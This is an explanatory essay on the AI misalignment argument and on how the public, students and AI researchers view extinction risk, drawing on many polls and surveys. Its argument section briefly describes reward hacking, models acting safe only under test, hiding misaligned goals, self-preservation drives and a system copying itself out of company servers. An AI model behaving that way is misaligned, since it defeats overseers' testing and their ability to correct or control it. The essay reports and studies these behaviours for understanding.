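# Why newcomers to computing find misalignment arguments unconvincing

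## What the misalignment argument says and what would count as a good objection

An artificial intelligence system is misaligned when it acts on goals or habits that differ from what its makers or users intended. According to the misalignment argument, people may be unable to correct such a system if it is capable enough, and the outcome could be disastrous, even human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, traces this worry to Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, founding figures of computing. Many people find the argument weak when they first meet it, and reply that the makers could add a rule against the bad behaviour or simply switch the machine off. Judging these replies requires some knowledge of the argument, which depends on how developers build these systems.

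### How a language model gets its behaviour

Most of the debate now concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. These are neural networks, made of layers of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. The largest models have billions or trillions of weights, which developers set by training the model in two main stages.

In pre-training, the network works through a huge amount of text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. After weeks or months, the model has learned a lot about language and the world, but it only continues text, so it makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and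 the algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people who compare answers, from a second model that imitates those people, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers can then connect the model to a web browser, a memory and other tools, which makes it an agent that can carry out tasks with many steps under little supervision.

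When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can find the faulty instruction and change it, but nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line, so there is no such instruction to find. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a small example of what training produces. Researchers looked inside Claude while it added 36 and 59 and found two parallel calculations, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Nobody had designed that method. When they asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Developers steer a model through its training data and the grades they give it, and they learn what it does largely by testing it.

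### The argument, step by step

Versions of the argument differ, but a modest one has four steps.

1. Developers train systems on objectives that only approximate what people want. An objective is the measure a system has to score well on. No computer can measure "helpful" or "safe" directly, so developers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in, much as a company that wants fewer injuries may reward its managers for fewer recorded injuries. Predicting the next word is one such stand-in, and it overlaps only partly with giving accurate help. Human approval comes closer, but people also approve of wrong answers that look right.

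2. Capable systems find ways to score well that nobody intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts the case of an agent whose reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Language models do similar things: in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study that returned to simple test worlds of this sort, leading models earned high visible reward while doing worse on safety goals that the reward left out. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a sound reward. One game-playing agent, which trained on levels where the coin always lay in the same spot, went to that spot even after researchers had moved the coin. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure a third possibility, reward-seeking, in which a system acts to please whatever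 grades it, even against the wishes of its users or developers.

3. Many different goals give a system reasons to keep running and to gain resources. A system that someone has switched off cannot finish its task, and money, computing power and access to other machines help with almost any task. This is the claim of instrumental convergence. It is contested, as is its usual companion, the orthogonality thesis, on which a high level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.

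4. People may not notice the problem, or may not correct it in time. Developers cannot yet read a model's goals reliably from its weights, so they rely heavily on tests, and good results can mislead them. In the four test environments of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models learned shortcuts such as appearing safe only in test-like situations. In some cases their normal performance score held steady or even rose while the shortcut became more common. A capable system with a misaligned goal would also have a reason to conceal it, because correction would get in the goal's way.

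The conclusion is that people could lose control of such a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining it extremely costly or impossible. The worst cases would be existential risks, which include both human extinction and a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Misalignment alone does not lead to these outcomes, because the system would also need the ability to undermine its overseers, and people would have to give it enough access to do damage. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) says that good enough safeguards might keep even a misaligned system under control.

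The early steps of the argument have better support than the later ones. Researchers have repeatedly watched systems exploit badly chosen rewards, but the path from there to catastrophe rests much more on reasoning about systems that do not yet exist. Thorstad, a philosopher and a critic of the argument, grants that we should expect some misalignment. By the usual definitions, a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would already be misaligned. The conclusion requires a far worse system, one that would disempower humanity to reach its goal, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments do not establish that anyone will build one. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The studies covered systems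 available up to mid-2025, and none made a strong case that its results would carry over to real use.

Newcomers often hear a bolder version of the argument than the four steps above. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning of people with opposing opinions on AI risk, and finds one pessimistic chain of reasoning in the words of 12 speakers. It includes the premise that most possible goals leave no place for humans, which the four steps don't need. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad takes as his target, states other premises explicitly. It holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. It also holds that building aligned agents will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Lastly, it holds that some misaligned agents will seek power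 over people, that this will scale up to the disempowerment of all humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. A reader who doubts the date, or the claim about most possible goals, has found a fault in one of these versions but may not have refuted the more modest four-step argument.

People also argue that AI is dangerous for reasons other than misalignment. AI Impacts, a research group, lists ten arguments for existential risk from AI, each with counterarguments. The one closest to the four steps concerns competent agents whose goals conflict with human welfare. Others concern the speed of change, competition between AI systems, or how AI could help people develop dangerous technologies.

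### Misalignment, misuse and ordinary failure

That last danger is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm and the system does what it was asked. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates misuse from misalignment and from mistakes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at or above human level across most mental work, though definitions vary. The paper defines it as a system that performs at the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

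Their example of misuse is a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. Their example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Their example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that survive human checking, although it has the information to tell that they are wrong.

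Mistakes, misuse and misalignment have different remedies, which helps to tell them apart. Better information would have saved the transmission line, and Shah and colleagues list greater capability among the remedies for mistakes. Restricting who may use the system would hinder the hacker. Neither measure does much about the confident wrong answers, and greater capability could make them harder to catch. Fixing misalignment does not prevent misuse either, because a system that faithfully carries out its user's wishes will also carry out a criminal's. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the two dangers as a possible dilemma.

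In practice the categories overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the company's computers. A fourth category, structural risk, covers harm that arises from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems when no single one is at fault. The distinctions still matter when interpreting surveys, because someone who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous may be thinking of fraudsters or of a chatbot that invents medical advice, and may never have considered misalignment.

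### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

The same difficulty affects the most widely reused sentence in this field, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names among the many signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also notes that leaders from Meta had not signed.

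Pollsters and researchers have since asked American voters, Harvard undergraduates and the audience of a public lecture whether they agree with this statement. Using the same wording makes the answers comparable, but the statement leaves out how AI would cause harm. Someone who expects terrorists to design a virus with AI can fully agree with it and still think the misalignment argument is nonsense. The statement also combines a claim about danger with a claim about priorities, so someone could accept all four steps of the argument and still disagree with the statement because other problems seem more urgent.

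### Who is a newcomer, and what "unconvinced" can mean

A newcomer is anyone meeting misalignment arguments for the first time, whether a beginner in computing, a non-technical user of chatbots, or an engineer with twenty years' experience who has never studied the subject. These people have different mental models of how computers and AI systems work, and an engineer's may be accurate for ordinary software but wrong for a language model.

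Few studies define the group so strictly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk by Soares, who heads an institute that argues the risk is grave. They asked people how much they had previously heard or read about the arguments, on a scale from "nothing at all" to "expert level". Of the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the talk, one chose "nothing at all" and 15 chose "a little". Those 16 are the closest to newcomers in the sample, though they rated their own knowledge.

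The same survey had separate questions for three things people often conflate: how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, how confident respondents were in that estimate, and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority. Someone can put the probability below five per cent and still want governments to act, given the stakes, while someone else can think the danger is real but rank it below unemployment or climate change. Strictly speaking, only someone who rejects the claim itself is unconvinced.

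People can also accept the conclusion without accepting the argument. Some defer to the experts who signed the 2023 statement. One reader of the AI Impacts list, who would count as worried in a poll, commented that AI was a real concern but that none of the ten arguments explained why very well.

### Telling a misunderstanding from a crux

An objection is a misunderstanding if it attacks a claim the argument does not make or assumes something false about how AI works. One example is the belief that a misaligned system would have to be conscious to be a threat, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes as a common misconception. The argument's four steps concern what a system does and what its training rewarded, not whether it is conscious. Clearing up the misunderstanding removes the objection, but the argument may still fail for some other reason.

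A crux is a question that would change a person's conclusion if they answered it differently. An objection points to a crux if informed people who understand the argument still disagree about the question it raises. Thorstad offers such an objection, restating the argument premise by premise, accepting that rewards go wrong and that power is useful for many goals, and then disputing whether AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Specialists disagree about questions of this kind, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes their disagreement about loss of control to differing expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

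The same basic objection can pass or fail this test depending on how someone states it. One example is the reply that an intelligent machine would know what we meant. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a textbook-style survey, calls it naïve to think that a system will do what we want because it is clever enough to work out what that is. A system can understand a request and still act on whatever its training rewarded, so this version of the reply doesn't answer the misalignment argument. Thorstad defends a more careful version, in which models that have learned from vast amounts of human writing also show a steady grasp of morality and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. Informed people disagree about whether a grasp of morality does restrain behaviour in that way, and whether it would continue to do so in far more capable systems.

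## How worried the public is, according to polls

Most of the public has probably never studied the misalignment argument, so if newcomers generally found it far-fetched, we would expect most people to dismiss the idea that AI could wipe people out. American pollsters found the reverse in September 2026. However, their figures vary widely with the question, and someone can agree that AI could end humanity without accepting any of the four steps.

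### The polls of September 2026

The highest recent figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September. Pollsters asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Seventy-three per cent were either very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent). Another 14 per cent were not so concerned and 11 per cent were not concerned at all.

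The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. These add up to 63 per cent, which press reports rounded to two-thirds. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none.

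CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from 18 September, reports that the public wants to slow AI development but not stop it. Most Americans polled worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though this was not their most common worry about AI models. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Sixty-four per cent thought development was too fast and 8 per cent too slow.

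All these polls came out during or just after unusually alarming news. Landymore writes that an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Public First began its interviews within days. Many respondents had therefore just heard that the people building AI thought it might kill everyone, and some of the worry in these figures may fade with the news.

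In Quinnipiac's poll, 53 per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March, so the September warnings do not seem to have shifted people's general opinion of AI very much. The warnings may still have raised the figure for human survival, since people can think about extinction separately from their daily lives.

### The trend since 2023

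A better way to measure change is to repeat one question in the same words, as the polling company YouGov has done. It asks how concerned people are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults, of whom 19 per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. That November, YouGov (2023) found 18 and 25 per cent among 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a low of 36 per cent for the two groups combined, from a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024 with nearly identical wording.

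By the spring of 2026, the share of Americans worried about extinction had recovered. YouGov (2026) questioned 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April and found 18 per cent very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. Given the margin of error of 3.8 points, that is the same result as three years earlier, even though AI systems had improved enormously in the meantime and half the country had started using them.

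Other worries did grow. The share of respondents expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults.

Although overall concern about extinction stayed level, liberals became more worried while conservatives changed little. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. Other September polls also found partisan differences. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks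 of AI very serious. The gap was narrower in the *Politico* poll, where 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 per cent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

Arguments about proxies and reward hacking should not appeal more to liberals than to conservatives, so the split probably depends on whom people trust. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down and dismissed warnings about extinction. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a matching reversal in confidence that AI will act in the public interest. Democrats were more confident than Republicans in late 2024 (56 against 45 per cent), but by August 2026 Republicans were more confident (56 against 44). Engagious (2026), which tested messages about AI that summer, told people they should worry about catastrophe because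 Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. If many people take their view of extinction from public figures, a change in the polls may be little evidence of how they judge the argument itself.

The political split does not appear in every kind of concern. Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 AI worries and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. Its statistical model explained only 8 per cent of the variation between people. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

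### Fear of the outcome and belief in the mechanism

Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more. Fifty-two per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Twelve per cent gave no opinion, and 2 per cent volunteered that they expected neither. This is the most direct evidence that the public fears misuse more than anything resembling misalignment.

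Even if everyone who chose autonomous agents was also among the 73 per cent worried about human survival, they would account for only 33 of those 73 points. By this rough comparison, at least 40 per cent of American adults, more than half of the worried group, are worried about survival without regarding autonomous AI as the greater danger.

These people do not necessarily reject the idea of AI acting by itself, since they had to pick one danger even if they feared both. When CBS News asked about AI acting on its own to harm people, and did not make respondents choose between dangers, most said they were worried. Someone can also accept the misalignment argument and still reasonably worry more about misuse, because criminals already use AI, while an AI takeover is a prediction.

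It is harder to establish what people imagine when they worry about autonomous AI. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who was mainly afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks. On the larger danger, he brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody, and said that "people relate to that". A pollster would count someone with that picture in mind as worried about autonomous AI. But the film's robots have little to do with a system that learns the wrong lesson from its training, and a person who fears them may find arguments about training baffling or dull.

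Poll questions about unintended harm are a little closer to the first steps of the misalignment argument. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 per cent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, but 51.7 per cent agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth agreed with both. "Harmful unintended outcomes" also includes much besides misalignment, such as job losses and badly tested medicines.

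More people worry about everyday harms from AI than about extinction. YouGov's survey of spring 2026 covered 15 such harms and showed each respondent a random ten. It found that 81 per cent were "very" or "somewhat" concerned about deepfakes (faked video and audio), 81 per cent about privacy, 76 per cent about the replacement of human jobs and 72 per cent about harmful weapons. The reinforcement of social biases worried the fewest people, at 65 per cent, but that was still 20 points more than the end of the human race. The item closest to the misalignment argument was a decline of human oversight in decision-making, which concerned 80 per cent, though respondents could have been thinking of a rogue AI system or of a bank that lets software refuse loans.

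In a separate survey about technology in general, YouGov asked about human extinction without naming AI. Forty-one per cent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, only slightly fewer than said so about AI. Some no doubt had AI or nuclear weapons in mind, but the similar figures suggest that part of the worry about AI is a broader unease about where technology is heading.

### How the wording changes the answer

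The share of Americans who count as worried about extinction from AI ranges from about a quarter to about three-quarters, depending on the question. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In an August 2023 YouGov poll of registered voters, reported by the radio station WIOD in *Poll* (2023), about three-quarters of each party believed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

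| Poll | Who answered | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2023, in WIOD | Registered voters | AI could someday threaten the human race's existence | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026 | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Public First for *Politico*, 13–15 September 2026, in The Express Tribune | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
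| YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

Fewer people agree as the claim gets stronger. Agreeing that something "could someday" be a threat takes less conviction than calling extinction likely. Timing accounts for some of the differences, because the Quinnipiac and *Politico* polls followed the September warnings and the two lowest figures came before them. But those warnings don't explain the large gap in the 2023 results. YouGov's usual question produced 46 per cent in April and 43 per cent in November of that year, while the "could someday" question, asked between those two polls, produced over 75 per cent.

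The word "concerned" also makes the answers hard to interpret, since it mixes how likely people think a disaster is with how bad they think it would be. For example, someone might think extinction is quite likely a thousand years from now and not be worried about it.

The answer options also affect the results. YouGov offers "not sure", and 18 per cent chose it in spring 2026. In Quinnipiac's poll, the concerned and the unconcerned add up to 98 per cent. People with no firm view probably chose "somewhat concerned" or "not so concerned" when a pollster asked them to place themselves, since it seems unlikely that so many made up their minds over the summer. Public First's scale had a moderate option in the middle, and without the people who chose it, the *Politico* figure would fall from 63 to 37 per cent. Experiments have also found that the answer format changes the probabilities people state.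 Fox News publishes its polls with a general warning that the wording and order of questions can influence results.

People are also fairly ready to predict human extinction. When YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes, 44 per cent thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70 per cent for nuclear weapons, 62 per cent for an act of God and 25 per cent for an alien invasion. Few of those respondents can have followed a detailed argument about aliens, so the last figure gives a rough idea of how many people will call a cause likely without one. Making people choose gives a better idea of which dangers they take most seriously. In August 2025 YouGov (2025) let 1,128 adult citizens name up to three likely causes of extinction, and the most common answers were nuclear war (55 per cent), climate change (34 per cent) and a pandemic (26 per cent).

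### Stated worry and behaviour

Few people who expect AI to end humanity treat it as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 25 per cent of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their two most important issues, and only about 2 per cent thought extinction likely and did name it. In total, 6 per cent of voters named AI, and most of them had not called extinction likely. They were presumably thinking of jobs or some other more immediate concern.

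People also keep using the technology. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* describes Pew's 2026 report, based mainly on a February survey of 5,119 adults. Forty-nine per cent used chatbots, up from about a third in 2024. Forty per cent expected AI to make society worse, and about two-thirds thought it was advancing too quickly. Of those who did not use chatbots, 60 per cent said it was because they weren't interested.

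These findings are only weak evidence that people don't mean what they tell pollsters. One person who gives up ChatGPT does nothing to prevent human extinction, and a voter may rank AI low because neither party seems likely to do much about it. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, suggests that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see an effect on their own lives. This fits YouGov's spring survey, in which 61 per cent expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19 per cent expected it to affect their own lives a lot. In the same survey, 64 per cent thought it would reduce the number of jobs in the country, while 36 per cent of those in work were concerned about their own job, hours or pay.

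Polls find wide support for strict rules on AI, but this doesn't necessarily show that people are worried about catastrophic risks. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the *Politico* poll, 48 per cent favoured a pause and 31 per cent favoured carrying on. Engagious found that people supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. People can also want AI companies under control because of deepfakes, electricity bills or a dislike of billionaires.

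People who report more use or knowledge of AI also report more worry about it. In YouGov's survey of extinction threats, 63 per cent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, the figure was 36 per cent overall and 49 per cent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Frequent users may read more news about AI, and people are poor judges of their own knowledge. Still, these results count against the view that familiarity with AI makes the fear go away.

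### How far the premise survives

The claim that newcomers dismiss the danger is wrong as a description of the American public. Only a minority dismissed it in every recent poll that asked how concerned people were or how large the risk was. The share was 25 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll, 22 per cent in *Politico*'s and, before the September warnings, 38 per cent in YouGov's. The Argument's figure of 27 per cent suggests that firm belief in catastrophe is also a minority position. A large group in between is uneasy but holds no firm view.

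The claim is more plausible if it is about the misalignment argument rather than the danger. None of these pollsters set out the argument's steps and asked whether they sounded plausible. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 78 per cent of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but that doesn't show they had heard this argument. A great many people may therefore fear the outcome but be people whom the reasoning would not persuade. They are most likely to be among the 40 per cent or more who worry about human survival without seeing autonomous AI as the greater threat.

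## Surveys of students, engineers and AI researchers

The polls relied on people's own accounts of how much they knew about AI, so surveys of computing students, engineers and AI researchers are a better guide to whether technical training makes people more receptive to the misalignment argument. Many trained people take the danger of extinction seriously, although most consider it unlikely and worry more about other things. It is harder to establish why some specialists are much more concerned than others.

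### Students

In April 2024 the Harvard Undergraduate Association asked all of the college's undergraduates for their views on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other media). *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers of 273 students, after excluding 53 who failed an attention check. About 40 per cent agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

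Ninety-eight of the students had taken a computer science class on AI or machine learning, and they were more likely to agree than the 175 who had not. If the two groups did not differ, a gap at least that large would appear in about one in 200 surveys (p = 0.005). About half of the students who had taken a class also expected AI to outdo humans at almost everything within 30 years, compared with around 40 per cent of the whole sample.

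The class may therefore have convinced students that AI will become very powerful without convincing them that it will be misaligned. The class may also have changed nothing, if the students who signed up already expected a lot from AI. Men agreed with the statement somewhat more often than women, so some of the gap could reflect who takes computer science. Computer science students were also overrepresented in the sample relative to the college as a whole, and a student group concerned with AI safety helped run the survey.

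Few students mentioned extinction when asked an open-ended question about their biggest concerns with generative AI. Nine did, compared with 44 who wrote about job losses, 17 about relying on AI too much, 16 about misinformation and 13 about misuse. One of the nine feared that superhuman systems would take over the world, either because a person told them to or without being told to, which covers both misuse and misalignment.

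*Assessing Computer Science Student Attitudes Towards AI Ethics and Policy* (Weichert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found more optimism among computer science students. It surveyed 117 students at a large American public university in autumn 2024, all taking courses in AI, machine learning or computing ethics. Two-thirds said they could explain how most AI technologies work. Seventy-three per cent thought that current AI tools did more good than harm, and 79 per cent expected the same of future tools. The students were also slightly more likely than an earlier sample of the British public to think that society would benefit from "a future full of AI".

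None of the questions mentioned extinction or misalignment, so the study doesn't show whether these students would accept the argument, but it gives some idea of what comes to mind unprompted. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the students, 11 called AI a net positive for society and two had mixed views. Six described it as a "tool". Six talked about its effect on jobs, and others mentioned false information, copyright, energy use and the danger of relying on AI too much. Weichert and colleagues list no worries about AI pursuing goals of its own.

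The students' most common worries were deepfakes and privacy. When asked what would matter most in the future, fewer chose these and more chose job losses and the effects of AI on people's emotions and behaviour. Weichert and colleagues suggest that students expect technical problems to be solved in time, and fear that students see solving them as somebody else's work. A student who expects this might well think of misalignment as one more bug that engineers will fix.

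### What AI researchers expect

The best-known figures on extinction risk from AI come from AI Impacts, which wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. In autumn 2023, 2,778 of them took its survey, a response rate of 15 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. But 48 per cent of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

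Survey respondents also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares report a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among the 1,321 researchers who received the question in its simplest form. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

Other researchers received one of two variants, listed in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One covered only the next 100 years, and the other was about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which is close to the conclusion of the misalignment argument. The median answer to each of the three versions was 5 or 10 per cent. Most researchers evidently don't regard loss of control as absurd, though they think it probably won't lead to disaster.

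In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several AI researchers objected to the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, refused to take part because many of the questions seemed to come from people already worried about extinction. For some questions, respondents had to assume that a machine able to outperform humans at every task would be built. Tim van Erven took part but later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply, and complained that AI Impacts had left out the conferences on AI ethics.

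AI Impacts has a good answer to the worry that the researchers who replied were unrepresentative. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", it paid people to take part, and 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end. If the questions about extinction had put many researchers off, more of them would have dropped out. The forecasts themselves are harder to defend. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but did not give them an even chance of doing every occupation that well until 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same.

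Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. In one experiment, participants saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were almost a million times lower than those given in the usual format. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents meant anything so small, since many gave 10 per cent or more. Still, the median of 5 per cent is better evidence that researchers don't dismiss the danger than it is of the danger's size.

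*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 researchers from the summer of 2024. In the first results, reported by Tech Brew (2025), 54 per cent thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 per cent thought the two were about equal, and 9 per cent saw more risks. The team also asked, "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they conclude from the replies that existential risk is not researchers' main concern.

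The two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest, because researchers, like the public, can worry more about everyday harms and still take the risk of extinction seriously. AI Impacts points out that the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 4 per cent, though AI Impacts has an obvious interest in the comparison.

Both surveys are old by the standards of the field. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". In a newer study by another group, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought 18 of the risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if society carried on as usual. A financial loss of over 100 billion dollars was enough to count as a catastrophe, so these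 figures are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

Many people who work on AI, however, worry about losing control of it. Of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

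This suggests that concern has grown since 2023, but none of these groups repeated the AI Impacts questions, so we can't tell by how much. Because employees chose whether to sign the statement, we also can't infer their colleagues' views from the number who signed. That number does show that many people with detailed knowledge of these systems are worried about controlling them.

### Field's survey of AI experts

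Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these differences. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10 per cent) responded. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also approached about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and some AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship, which funded the survey.

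Academics made up 66 per cent of the sample, people in industry 16 per cent and safety researchers 9 per cent. The safety researchers' average scores are all exact sevenths, which implies that only seven of them rated the statements. The industry averages imply only about 14 people.

Respondents rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in interviews with Vael Gates. AGI here meant a system that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

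| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
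| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

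Academics and people in industry gave similar answers to most of the statements. The safety researchers answered differently, most of all on whether catastrophic risks are overstated and whether we can always turn AI off. They differed much less on whether advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation, which half of all respondents expected. People in industry were the most likely to think the risks are overstated, but they also disagreed most strongly with the claim that safety work wastes time.

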